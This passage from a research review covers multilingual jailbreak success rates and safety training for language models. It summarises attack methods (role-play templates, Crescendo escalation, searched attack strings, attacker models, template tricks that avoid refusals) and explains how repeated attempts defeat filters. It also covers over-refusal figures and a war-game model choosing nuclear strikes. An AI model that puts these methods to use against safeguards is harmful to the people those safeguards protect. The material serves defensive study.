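| Afrikaans | 15.6% | 4.8% | 9.8% | 6.0% |
| Bengali | 15.9% | 5.7% | 11.1% | 6.7% |
| Nepali | 27.6% | 6.7% | 7.6% | 3.8% |

On average, Qwen3-8B's rate was 4.3 points higher in the other six languages than in English, and cases of safe reasoning followed by an unsafe answer rose by 4.1 points. For Gemma 4, the increases were 3.7 and 3.0 points. Failure to act on safe reasoning could therefore account for most of the average gap. It explains less than half of Qwen3-8B's large gap in Nepali, where the reasoning itself was often unsafe.

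Zhang and colleagues then disabled a small set of components that seemed to carry information from the reasoning to the answer. Averaged over the languages, Gemma 4's rate of unsafe answers rose from 8% to 52%, compared with 9% when they disabled the same number at random. Disabling the chosen components may have damaged other safeguards too, but the experiment suggests that the answer's safety depends on information passing from the reasoning to the answer, which safe reasoning alone doesn't guarantee.

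Sarvam-30B, the model for English and Indian languages, has a similar weakness. Kompella and Mahajan found that it refused unevenly across languages, even though it seemed to reason mostly in English. In its reasoning about requests in Indian languages, 90% to 95% of the characters were plain Latin ones.

These experiments compared different pieces of English reasoning, so they don't show what would happen if a model reasoned in the language of the request. The language a model reasons in can have a large effect on other decisions. In a war game described in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), a Claude Sonnet model given an English prompt launched nuclear weapons in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. Changing only the language of the prompt had a much smaller effect. The instruction itself also mattered, because the model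 launched in only 40% of runs with the English prompt when it wasn't told which language to reason in.

Models generally reason better in English, so reasoning in a low-resource language might not help them handle harmful requests safely. But *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025) found that models sometimes make mistakes when they translate a question into English, and that they would probably avoid those mistakes by reasoning in the original language. A model that mistranslates a Zulu request at the start may spend the rest of its reasoning checking the wrong request.

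## How success varies with model size, version and settings

A larger model would probably mistranslate fewer Zulu requests, but this could help the attacker as easily as the defender. Because it understands rare languages better, it can give an attacker real help where a small model writes nonsense. Attackers can also benefit because a larger model makes better use of long or complicated prompts, including those designed to mislead it. But a larger model also recognises harm more reliably, which helps the defender if safety training has taught the model to refuse.

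### Attacks that small models cannot follow

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, tested 59 open models with 135 million to 5 billion weights, small enough to run on a phone or laptop. They asked each model 70 harmful questions, both plainly and with each of 11 jailbreaks. The jailbreaks included role-play templates, persuasive rewording, strings of characters found by computer search, and Crescendo, a conversation that starts harmlessly and escalates. For 61% of the models, the average success rate across the plain questions and the 11 jailbreaks was above 40%. More than a third of the models gave harmful answers to over half of the plain questions.

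Model size explained very little of the variation in attack success. The rank correlation between a model's size and the average success rate of attacks on it was 0.11 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is not statistically significant. Models with higher scores on MMLU, an exam that measures general ability, gave fewer harmful answers to plain questions (−0.71) but more in Crescendo conversations (0.54).

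The first of these correlations may partly reflect who made the models. Google, Microsoft and Alibaba built many of the more capable ones and probably spent more on safety training. Comparing models within one family reduces this problem. The table shows success rates for Alibaba's Qwen3 models, including a larger one that Wang and colleagues added for comparison. The SimpleAdaptive attack combines an elaborate template with a string found by random search, and AutoDAN evolves long role-play prompts.

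| Qwen3 model (weights) | Plain question | SimpleAdaptive | Crescendo | AutoDAN | Average of all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 36% | 41% | 30% | 49% | 45% |
| 1.7 billion | 24% | 60% | 39% | 70% | 50% |
| 4 billion | 23% | 70% | 39% | 49% | 41% |
| 14 billion | 20% | 96% | 46% | 10% | 41% |

Larger models answered fewer plain questions, but SimpleAdaptive succeeded against them far more often. AutoDAN was the exception, as it rarely succeeded against the largest model. With 70 questions, a gap of three percentage points is only about two questions, but the opposite trends for plain questions and SimpleAdaptive are too large to dismiss.

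Some small models resist complicated attacks only because they can't follow them. The smaller of two MobiLlama models gave harmful answers to 53% of plain questions but only 1% of those in Crescendo conversations. Model families that resisted complicated attacks also gave the least relevant replies. Even when attacks succeeded, the answers were often poor. One TinyLlama model, asked how to hurt people, mostly repeated a generic phrase about sharp objects.

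There is less evidence on long prompts. Microsoft released Phi-3-mini with context windows of 4,000 and 128,000 tokens. Three attacks with lengthy prompts had success rates 11 to 16 percentage points higher on the version with the longer window, but plain questions had a rate only 3 points higher. Role-play templates usually fit easily into 4,000 tokens, though, so the extra training for long text may matter more than the window's size.

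Differences in training could outweigh differences in size. Seven releases of the same 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama model answered between 47% and 73% of the plain questions. In one MiniCPM model, an extra stage of training on human preferences raised the share answered from 19% to 46%. Wang and colleagues suspect that such training rewards helpfulness and makes models refuse less often when its examples include too little about safety.

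### Low success in Bengali and Swahili

Wang and colleagues also translated the plain questions into six languages. The table shows average success rates, which were calculated from their results for individual models. It gives averages for all 59 models and for two groups based on the languages that the developers officially support. The seven models in neither group support English and Chinese.

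| Language | All 59 models | 17 models supporting at least eight languages | 35 models supporting only English |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 39% | 20% | 52% |
| Italian | 26% | 21% | 27% |
| Chinese | 24% | 19% | 27% |
| Korean | 18% | 21% | 16% |
| Arabic | 13% | 15% | 13% |
| Bengali | 7% | 5% | 7% |
| Swahili | 6% | 6% | 6% |

The English-only models gave far fewer harmful answers in every other language than in English, which is the reverse of the usual language gap. The multilingual models were about as easy to attack in Italian, Chinese and Korean as in English. Wang and colleagues think the low rates in Swahili are probably because the models couldn't write coherent text in it. The classifier that scored the answers may also have missed some harmful ones, because it was built on Llama 2, which was trained mostly on English.

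If inability protects the smallest models, attacks should succeed more often as models learn a language and less often once they know it well enough to recognise harm. The Qwen2.5 family fits this pattern. In Bengali, attacks succeeded 4% of the time against the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights and 13% of the time against the one with 3 billion. Atil and colleagues, using different requests and a different judge, found rates of 28% at 7 billion and 1.5% at 14 billion. In Swahili, which has less text online, the rates were 1% to 4% for the three small models and still 45% for the 14-billion model. So the most vulnerable models may be those that have just become competent in a language.

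The Qwen3 models fit this pattern less well. The success rate of attacks in Swahili fell from 20% to 9% to 3% as model size rose from 0.6 to 4 billion weights, and the rate in Bengali was zero for all three models. The larger models may have refused more often, or the judge may have mistaken some of the smallest model's nonsense for harmful advice.

A simple check can separate inability from refusal. The tester sends harmless requests in the same language, on similar subjects and of similar length, and measures u, the share that get a useful answer. The tester then sorts the replies to the harmful requests into harmful answers, refusals and unusable text. If h is the share of harmful answers, then

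adjusted success rate = h / u

estimates how often the model would help if it could always use the language. Two invented models show why this matters.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests with a useful answer (u) | 12% | 96% |
| Harmful requests with a harmful answer (h) | 6% | 6% |
| Harmful requests refused | 6% | 90% |
| Harmful requests with unusable text | 88% | 4% |
| Adjusted success rate | 50% | 6% |

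Both models have the same attack success rate, but Model B is refusing and Model A is mostly failing to write the language. With better training in the language and no change in its safety, Model A would help with about half of the harmful requests. The adjustment assumes that inability affects harmful and harmless requests equally, and that the model seldom refuses harmless ones, since over-refusal also lowers u. When u is very low, the estimate depends on only a few answers, so the test can't measure safety in that language.

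### Size and adversarial training

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) measured how the benefits of adversarial training (training a model on attacks against it) change with model size. Most of their tests used classifiers that choose between two labels, such as spam or not spam. This let them compare models with 7.6 million to 14 billion weights without having to decide what counts as harmful. In most tests, the attacker added a short string of tokens to the end of the text to make the model choose the wrong label.

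Among models without safety training, larger models were not reliably harder to attack. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion weights was easier to fool than one with 124 million, and size made no difference in a task that compared the lengths of words.

The pattern was clearer for Qwen2.5 chat models, which had received safety training. Before any attack, the smallest refused about 56% of harmful requests and the largest 98%. Among the requests each model had refused, attacks succeeded less often against larger models. Howe and colleagues attribute this to larger models learning more from each safety example. Their results with classifiers support that explanation, because larger classifiers needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach the same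 robustness, although each round took more computation.

On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it under 5% for every model size. This protection only partly extended to new forms of attack. When the attack string was moved from the end of the text to 90% of the way through, large models kept most of their protection, but small ones kept less. No model reliably resisted a string placed at the start. Wang and colleagues found a similar limit in three small chat models. Training against SimpleAdaptive cut the average success rate across all 12 attack methods from 58% to 10%, but Crescendo worked almost as well as before.

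Howe and colleagues also asked which side gains more when both spend more on computation. For a fixed model size, the computation A that an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time grew roughly as

A = c · D^s

where D is the computation spent on adversarial training and c is a constant for that size. The exponent s was below 1 for every size they studied. If s were 0.5, for example, a defender who spent four times as much would only double the attacker's cost. But larger models were also more expensive to attack for a given amount of training, and the researchers suggest that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if this continues.

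This is a long extrapolation from a spam filter. The formula also leaves out an advantage for the defender, who trains the model once, while the attacker in these tests had to search for a new string for every input. The main attack needed the model's weights, so the result doesn't show how size affects translation, many-shot attacks or repeated requests.

### Attackers and targets of different ability

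Attackers often use one language model to write jailbreaks for another, so a target's safety depends partly on how good the attacking model is. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target. They first fine-tuned 22 open models not to refuse to attack, then ran four automated attacks using 50 HarmBench requests, with up to 25 attempts per request.

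Better models were better attackers. Success, averaged over targets, rose almost in a straight line with the attacker's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. For most targets, success depended on the gap between the two models' scores. If the attacker scores a and the target scores t, the formula for a typical target is

success rate = σ(1.73 · [logit(a) − logit(t)] − 0.79)

where logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p)) and σ, as before, turns any number into a probability. An attacker that scores 60% would succeed on about 65% of the requests to a target that scores 40%, on 31% for a target that also scores 60%, and on 8% for one that scores 80%.

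The same formula implies that a model can become less safe after release without changing, because attackers get access to better models. A success rate measured with a 2025 attacker model probably underestimates how often an attacker with a 2026 open model would succeed.

Panfilov and colleagues also predict that human testers will become less effective as models surpass them. They calculated this from an assumed human exam score of 89.8%, without testing any people. The formula they used doesn't account for what a person can learn from one attack and apply to the next. A person can also use a language model to help.

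Four early Llama models were far more robust to attack than their exam scores predicted, and the researchers left them out of the main curve. They suspect that Meta's safety training made these models robust but also made Llama 2 refuse some harmless requests. Later Llama models followed the general trend. If the researchers are right, strong safety training can make a model much harder to attack than its ability suggests.

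The small-model evaluation by Wang and colleagues contains a second possible exception. It lists Vicuna 13B, a weak model from 2023, as the attacker in PAIR, a method that rewrites a request after each failure. PAIR still succeeded on 73% of the questions to Qwen3-14B, a much more capable model. PAIR was also one of the four attacks behind the formula, but Panfilov and colleagues gave every target a cautious system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), while the small-model tests used each model's default settings. This difference could explain much of the disagreement. If so, the formula's exact numbers apply only to targets with that prompt.

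### Open and hosted models on the same test

Hosted models, which users can reach only through the developer's service, usually resist attacks better than open ones in published tests, but the tests often differ. Panfilov and colleagues used the same requests, attacks and system prompt for both kinds. The curve they had fitted to open Qwen2.5 models closely predicted the success rates for hosted reasoning models from Google and OpenAI. The hosted models were harder to attack, but by about as much as their exam scores would suggest. This comparison covers only one end of the curve, because every hosted model had a higher exam score than every attacker. A stronger attacker might reveal a difference between the two kinds.

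Other comparisons are less well matched. Anthropic (2026) reports results on a benchmark of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the model reads. The results include three open models, Qwen 3.8, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3, but these were not tested on the tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen. Most of Claude Haiku 5.5's failures were on those tasks, where the attacker's success rate was 24%, compared with 0.2% for coding. An overall average would therefore make the open models look better than they should.

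### Newer versions

The same results from Anthropic help separate the effect of a model's age from that of its size. Haiku is the smallest Claude model. On the prompt injection benchmark, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 83.2% of the time against Haiku 4.5, 7.1% against Haiku 5.5 and 1.0% against the larger Claude Opus 5.5. For harmful requests, the model's version mattered more than its size.

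| Model | Harmful coding requests refused | Harmful computer tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.6% | 58.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 84.3% | 82.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85.2% | 79.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.0% | 79.5% |

Haiku 5.5 refused slightly more often than the much more capable Opus 5.5 on both tests. It also helped with more of the permitted security requests than Haiku 4.5 did.

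Newer versions aren't always safer. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a document that includes the model's safety results, Anthropic reports that the model responded harmlessly to 94.7% of single harmful requests, compared with 96.9% for Fable 5. Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and the more recent Opus 5 (96.3%) came from questions about illegal drugs, where Fable 5.1 refused the explicit request but then gave practical details to make drug use safer. The graders were deliberately strict about such answers.

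These figures are for the model without a system prompt. With the system prompt used on Anthropic's website, Fable 5.1's rate rose to 99.5%, so the share of harmful responses fell from 5.3% to 0.5%. This change is much larger than any difference between these models. System prompts can also increase over-refusal. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports an over-refusal rate of 0.6% without the website's prompt and 1.5% with it.

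Small differences between versions may also come from changes to the test. The Sonnet 5 card reports a harmless rate of 98.5% for Fable 5 on the website, and the later Fable 5.1 card reports 99.5% for the same model. Anthropic attributes such differences to routine updates to the evaluation.

### Languages and reasoning modes in the system cards

Both cards cover Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. They omit Bengali, Swahili and the languages with the highest attack success rates in earlier sections, such as Zulu, Yoruba, Tajik and Hmong. The headline tables combine all seven languages into one figure, so a large gap between languages may not show. If each language had the same number of prompts, an overall rate of 96.3% could mean 96.3% in every language, or 99% in six of them and about 80% in the seventh.

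The figures don't separate reasoning modes either. For Sonnet and Opus models, Anthropic averages the results with reasoning on and off. Fable and Mythos models always reason, so their figures cover only that mode. These tables therefore don't show whether reasoning made a particular model safer, and a comparison between Opus and Fable mixes the effect of the model with the effect of the mode. Publishing the results for each language and mode separately would solve both problems without new tests.

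### Which settings matter

Wang and colleagues found that running Qwen2.5 models with less precise weights, a common way to fit a model on a phone, slightly lowered attack success. With the best method they tried, the drop was 15.9%.

| Setting | Effect on attack success | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model, plain request in English | Usually lower | Moderate; holds within several families, but not without safety training |
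| Larger model, complicated jailbreak | Often higher among small models | Moderate; depends on the jailbreak |
| Larger model, low-resource language | May rise, then fall | Weak; pieced together from different tests |
| Longer context window | Higher for long prompts | Weak; one pair of models |
| More capable attacking model | Higher | Strong for automated attacks; untested for people |
| Adversarial training | Much lower for similar attacks, little change for some others | Strong for classifiers, moderate for chat models |
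| Newer version | Often lower, with exceptions | Moderate; mostly one developer's own tests |
| Developer's system prompt | Lower, sometimes with more over-refusal | Strong for single requests to Claude models |
| Higher temperature | Little change for one attempt, higher for many | Moderate |
| More reasoning | Lower or higher | Mixed |
| Less precise weights | Slightly lower | Weak; one model family |

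## Extending safety training to more languages

A developer whose model refuses less reliably in Swahili than in English can add safety training in Swahili, but that may not be enough. When Shen and colleagues trained Llama 2 on equal numbers of translated examples in every language, the model still improved least in the low-resource languages. Lemofouet and colleagues sort newer methods by what they change: the training examples, the training objective (the quantity that training optimizes), or selected parts of the model's weights.

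All of these methods can make a model refuse more often. It is harder to make the model refuse in languages outside the training data without weakening its other abilities or causing it to refuse harmless requests.

### Training examples in more languages

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common way to train refusals. The developer supplies two replies to the same request, and training makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) used DPO on two Llama 3.1 models whose refusal direction had been removed, which had eliminated most of their refusals. Language models wrote the harmful requests directly in each of 12 European languages. The table shows average attack success rates in Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

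| Training data | Examples | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Llama 3.1, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.0% | 68.7% |
| English only | 2,889 | 3.3% | 9.1% |
| All languages except English | 31,779 | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| All 12 languages | 34,668 | 6.0% | 0.8% |

The larger model benefited greatly from training in all 12 languages. In Slovenian, for example, its rate was 19.8% after English-only training and 1.5% after training on the full set. The smaller model did slightly better with English alone. The full set was 12 times as large as the English set, so some of the larger model's improvement may come from the extra examples rather than the extra languages. All six languages also have far more text online than Zulu or Hmong.

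More training examples don't always help. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a study of Hindi in which 40,000 translated examples, filtered for quality, worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones. The study tested alignment in general rather than refusals. Filtering may matter even more for safety data, since translation models sometimes soften harmful requests.

Another option is to start from text that local people wrote. In *Safe at the Margins*, Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025) did this for Singlish, an English creole spoken in Singapore. They built prompts, half safe and half unsafe, from posts on a Singaporean forum and local Reddit communities, and had GPT-4o write the refusals. They then trained SEA-Lion, a version of Llama 3 8B for Southeast Asian languages, with several methods, including Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO). KTO needs only a good or bad label for each reply,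 so it can learn from a single good answer to a safe prompt, while DPO needs a pair of replies.

| Training | Toxic replies to unsafe prompts | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5% | 0.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 9.8% | 1.2% |
| DPO | 7.4% | 69.4% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 8.1% | 24.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then KTO on unsafe prompts only | 8.4% | 30.6% |
| Fine-tuning, then KTO on both kinds | 8.7% | 1.0% |

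The last two rows show that leaving safe prompts out of the final stage made the model refuse 31% of safe prompts instead of 1%, for almost no gain in safety. A model trained only on harmful requests can do well by refusing everything. The dataset of Krasnodębska and colleagues contains only harmful requests, so their low attack success rates could hide the same problem.

The abstract of the Singlish paper reports a 99% reduction in toxicity, but toxicity fell from 50.5% to 8.7%, which is a reduction of 83%. The 8.7% probably overstates the harm, because the same model refused 99.6% of unsafe prompts, so nearly all the replies flagged as toxic also counted as refusals. Lim and colleagues did not train a model on translated text for comparison, so we can't tell how much the local text contributed.

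Collecting local text for dozens of languages would be slow. *How I Aligned Your Model* describes a faster method that uses templates. A language model replaces the harmful words in an English request with labelled blanks, such as one for an illegal substance, and translates the rest. The template no longer looks harmful, so the model is less likely to refuse to translate it. The model then fills the blanks with harmful terms, harmless ones or names from the local culture.

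The team produced more than a million prompts in 44 languages this way. They fine-tuned four chat models on refusals and harmless answers, then applied DPO. The table shows each model before and after both stages.

| Model | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3% → 1.4% | 10.3% → 6.3% | 63.3 → 51.4 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 2.3% → 1.3% | 23.2% → 6.0% | 80.2 → 72.4 |
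| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5% → 2.9% | 2.7% → 19.8% | 83.0 → 76.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 5.3% | 84.0 → 68.5 |

All four models answered fewer harmful requests, and the gains were nearly as large in languages outside the training data. But Olmo refused seven times as many harmless requests, and every model lost 7 to 16 points in mathematics. The team suspects that the general instruction data they mixed in was the cause. Some of the extra refusals may have been reasonable, because native or fluent speakers who reviewed a sample of the prompts agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels.

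The test prompts used different source requests but the same template method, which may make the results look better than they are. On an independent set of multilingual attacks, all four models improved slightly from rates already about 2% or lower. On an independent toxicity test, two improved and two got slightly worse.

### Harms specific to a culture

A translated safety dataset usually covers the same subjects as the original. A request about an American extremist group is still about that group in Hausa, and a slur known only in northern Nigeria may not appear in the data at all. A model can therefore learn to refuse requests in Hausa without learning what is dangerous in Hausa-speaking regions.

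Some of these failures occur on harmless requests. Lemofouet and colleagues cite examples in which a model answering in Hausa described toxic local products as safe for people. More refusal training would not fix this, because it is reasonable to ask whether a product is safe. The model has to have learned that the product is poisonous, a fact that English safety data is unlikely to mention.

The template method allows a more controlled test, since the same request can contain either a generic term or a local name. Local names lowered the attack success rate for five of seven leading open models on one set of requests and six of seven on the other. When the surrounding wording was held fixed, generic and local versions succeeded about equally often, but fewer than half of the requests that worked in at least one version worked in both. *How I Aligned Your Model* concludes that local versions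 expose failures that translation misses.

This may overstate the role of culture, because swapping one generic term for another also changed the results. Testing only one version of each template missed about half of the templates that some version could break. Comparing two generic versions in the same way would show how much of the difference comes from the local names.

### Refusals copied from a stronger model

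A developer who lacks good examples can train a model on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation. Lemofouet and colleagues describe an attempt by Max Zhang and colleagues (2026) to train open multilingual models on refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini. Without filtering, this raised jailbreak success by up to 16.6 percentage points. The proposed explanation is that some of o1-mini's refusals were ambiguous and confused the models. For instance, a reply that declines a request but then discusses it in detail could teach a model that such detail is acceptable.

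Filtering out the ambiguous replies reduced the damage, but this may be hard to automate in many languages. A filter could make the same mistake as the judge in the Singapore-led exercise and keep harmful answers that open with a warning.

### Carrying a preference over from English

Preference training with translated pairs treats every language separately, although the model may already have a strong preference for safe replies in English. In *MPO*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) (not the team that separated harmfulness from refusal) use that preference as a target for other languages. MPO stands for multilingual reward gap optimization. For a request x with a safe reply s and an unsafe reply u, the reward gap is

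RG = (1/|s|) · log P(s | x) − (1/|u|) · log P(u | x)

where |s| and |u| are the lengths of the replies in tokens. Dividing by length matters because unsafe replies tend to be longer, and a longer text is less probable.

On 100 requests, Llama 3.1 8B had an average gap of 1.58 in English and 0.05 in Swahili. In English, a typical token in the safe reply was therefore about five times as probable as one in the unsafe reply (e^1.58 ≈ 4.9), while in Swahili the two were almost equally probable. Attacks succeeded 9% of the time in English and 57% in Swahili.

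MPO trains the model to minimise

(β · RG_target − RG_English)² + ‖h − h₀‖²

averaged over the training requests. The first term pulls the gap in the target language towards the English gap, which the original model supplies and which stays fixed. β is a scaling factor. The second term keeps the model's activations for English requests, h, close to their original values, h₀, so that English doesn't get worse. If β is 1, the first term for the average Swahili request starts at (0.05 − 1.58)², or about 2.3, and reaches zero when the Swahili gap is also 1.58.

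Zhao and colleagues trained on only 100 requests in each of seven languages. On MultiJail, their method cut the average attack success rate for Llama 3.1 8B from 31.9% to 6.0%, while DPO on the same data cut it to 14.7%. In Swahili, the rate fell from 37.8% to 10.8% with their method and to 37.1% with DPO. The rate for messages that mixed several languages fell from 18.1% to 1.6%. Scores for knowledge, reasoning and conversation in the target languages stayed about the same or improved.

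The English signal seems essential. Using the Bengali gap as the target instead raised the average attack success rate to 58.2%. Replacing each request's English gap with the overall average of 1.58 brought only limited gains. Adding more data had diminishing returns for MPO and eventually made some other methods worse.

The scoring counted irrelevant replies as successes for the attacker, so some of the improvement may come from clear refusals replacing irrelevant replies. The main evaluation also didn't measure over-refusal, although all the training pairs concerned safety.

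### Making translations look alike inside the model

In *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) train the model to refuse in English and add a second objective, the multilingual consistency loss, which rewards similar activations for the same request in different languages. They use translated requests but no translated replies.

For each request, they take the activation at the last token in each of ten languages, apply a learned linear transformation and scale the result to length one. The ten vectors form the columns of a matrix. Its singular values, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, measure how far the columns extend along a series of perpendicular directions. If every column points the same way, only σ₁ is above zero. The loss for one request is

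L = −log( e^(σ₁/τ) / Σⱼ e^(σⱼ/τ) )

where τ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes large singular values from small ones. With two languages whose vectors have cosine similarity c (and c is not negative), the singular values are √(1 + c) and √(1 − c). Vectors at right angles give 1 and 1, and a loss of 0.69. If c is 0.8 and τ is 0.2, the values are 1.34 and 0.45, and the loss is only 0.01. Training adds this loss, multiplied by a weight, to the ordinary English safety objective.

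Bu and colleagues also reran MPO on their own data. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5 7B.

| Measure | Original model | English DPO | MPO | English DPO with consistency loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe replies in English, first test | 93.3% | 99.4% | 81.1% | 99.4% |
| Safe replies in Swahili, first test | 6.1% | 7.2% | 4.4% | 92.8% |
| Attack success in Swahili, MultiJail | 30.8% | 25.1% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
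| Attack success in five languages outside the training data, MultiJail | 8.1% | 3.6% | 3.6% | 0.5% |
| Multilingual exam score | 55.2 | 54.6 | 52.3 | 52.7 |

The consistency loss worked well even in languages left out of training, where MPO did no better than English DPO. English DPO alone did less to even out safety across languages as the Qwen2.5 models grew from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. This fits the Llama results above, where English-only training carried over less well to other languages in the larger model.

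The two Swahili rows look contradictory. After MPO, only 4.4% of replies counted as safe on the first test, yet attacks on MultiJail succeeded only 0.3% of the time. The MultiJail judge had a separate category for nonsense and irrelevant replies, while the first test's judge scored each reply from 0 to 10. Most of the Swahili replies were probably unusable rather than harmful. If so, the rise from 6.1% to 92.8% partly reflects the model writing recognisable refusals more often. Bu and colleagues note that the model often answers in English when the request is in a low-resource language, and that it blocks requests it is unsure about.

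Over-refusal is therefore a serious concern, but none of their three test sets contains harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. When they damaged 30% of the translated training sentences by cutting them short or adding irrelevant text, the safe-reply rate stayed at about 97%, but the exam score fell to 45.8. They see the stable safety rate as a sign of robustness, but a model that had learned to refuse any request it only partly understood would produce the same result.

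### Editing the weights directly

Some researchers try to avoid most of the training by changing a small part of the model. In *Soteria*, Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2025) edit attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. They first give the model worked examples of simple tasks in each language, such as naming a country's capital, and record each head's average activation. They then shuffle the answers in the examples, so the model does badly, and restore one head's recorded activation at a time. They edit the heads that do most to bring back the right answer.

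To find out what to remove, they fine-tune a copy of the model on harmful answers and subtract the original weights from the copy's. They keep the part of this difference, H, that belongs to the chosen heads:

new weights = original weights − λH

where λ sets the size of the edit. This changes about 3% of the weights. The abstract describes these heads as the ones most responsible for harmful content, but the selection measures how much they help with ordinary tasks.

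The table shows attack success rates on MultiJail requests before and after a version of the edit that uses the same heads for all 12 languages tested.

| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2 7B | Mistral 7B | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 43% → 26% | 35% → 25% | 35% → 12% | 21% → 4% |
| Arabic | 32% → 23% | 8% → 8% | 32% → 28% | 21% → 18% |
| Thai | 49% → 34% | 26% → 8% | 33% → 28% | 21% → 20% |
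| Bengali | 34% → 32% | 14% → 11% | 20% → 2% | 16% → 15% |
| Tamil | 52% → 22% | 47% → 34% | 10% → 4% | 26% → 22% |

The effect is uneven. On the team's own benchmark, the edit made Phi-3.5-mini less safe in five of the 12 languages, including Thai, where the rate rose from 5% to 16%. Scores on two English tests of knowledge and truthfulness barely changed, but those tests don't measure whether the model lost ability in Tamil or Bengali. The team selected the heads using all 12 languages, so the results don't show how well the edit works in other languages.

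In *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, Liang, Wang and Wang (2026) edit individual neurons instead. They look for "safety neurons", whose activations differ most between harmful and harmless requests. Strengthening the English safety neurons made responses in several other languages safer, by varying amounts. Low-resource languages shared fewer safety neurons with English, so strengthening the English ones may do little for them.

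Liang and colleagues therefore calculate a change to the weights, ΔW, that makes harmful requests in low-resource languages activate these neurons as they would in English. It minimises

‖X_harm · ΔW − D‖² + γ‖X_safe · ΔW‖² + λ‖ΔW‖²

where X_harm and X_safe are the neurons' inputs for harmful and harmless requests, and D is the change needed to match English. The second term penalises any effect on harmless requests and the third keeps the edit small. They also limit the number of independent directions in which the weights can change. A formula gives the best edit directly, so no gradual training is needed.

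A case with one input and one weight shows the trade-off. Suppose a harmful request has an input of 2, a harmless one has an input of 1, and D is 3. With γ and λ at zero, the best change to the weight is 1.5, which fully corrects the harmful request but also shifts the harmless one by 1.5. Raising γ to 4 reduces the best change to 0.75, which halves both the shift for the harmless request and the correction for the harmful one.

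A real model has thousands of inputs, so the edit can use those that matter mainly for harmful requests. Liang and colleagues report that the edit greatly reduced attack success in low-resource languages and had little effect on general reasoning. But if a model barely distinguishes harmful from harmless requests in a language, as the Minionese probes suggested for Yoruba and Zulu, the edit can't correct its responses to harmful requests without also disturbing its responses to harmless ones.

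A related method combines editing with training. In models that read both images and text, *One Anchor for All* (2026) uses English data to train only the safety neurons that several languages share. The safety improvement carried over to other languages.

### Attackers who adapt

Most of these experiments used fixed prompts, but Banerjee and colleagues also tested the edited Llama 3.1 against two existing jailbreaks. One turns a request into its opposite to get around the refusal, and its success rate in low-resource languages fell from 62% to 36%. The other removes the refusal direction from the model's weights, and its rate fell from 61% to 36%. Neither attack was designed to counter the edit. Someone who has the weights and knows the method could try to reverse the edit.

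An attacker without the weights can still repeat a request, reword it or carry on a conversation. The template tests used single messages and took only the model's most likely reply, so the low rates after training don't measure what would happen after a hundred varied attempts. Long prompts may also be a problem, because the safety training that Anil and colleagues tested left the many-shot curve about as steep as before. Training in Swahili could have the same limitation. Developers could check by running many-shot and best-of-N attacks in Swahili before and after training.

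## Filters and usage limits around the model

A company that runs a model for other people can also add protections against harmful answers outside the model itself. Guard models check requests and replies, which lowers the chance that a single attempt succeeds. They can also make repeated attempts less independent, because a guard that blocks a request once may block it every time. Usage limits and account suspensions reduce the number of attempts each customer can make.

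Suppose a model gives a harmful answer on 10% of attempts at any request, and a filter stops 99% of those answers. If the filter misses a random 1% of them, an attacker who keeps trying can eventually get a harmful answer to every request. If it misses all harmful answers to the same 1% of requests and catches the rest, repeated attempts soon stop helping. The table shows the share of requests for which the attacker receives at least one harmful answer.

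| Attempts per request | No filter | Filter with random misses | Filter that always misses the same requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 65% | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| 100 | 100% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 63% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 1.0% |

A test with one attempt per request can't distinguish a filter that misses at random from one that always misses the same requests. Random misses only force the attacker to make about 100 times as many attempts. A filter with consistent misses blocks most requests however often the attacker tries, but it gives no protection against the rest.

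Real filters' misses fall somewhere between consistent and random. The guard model tested on Gemma 2 was closer to consistent, because its misses were concentrated on a few requests. An attacker can make a filter's misses more random by rewording or translating the request, so that the filter classifies a different text each time.

### Guard models in many languages

An input guard can stop an attack before the main model writes anything. An output guard can catch a harmful reply even when the wording of the request hid the harm. Both need to work in the language being used, which the attacker chooses.

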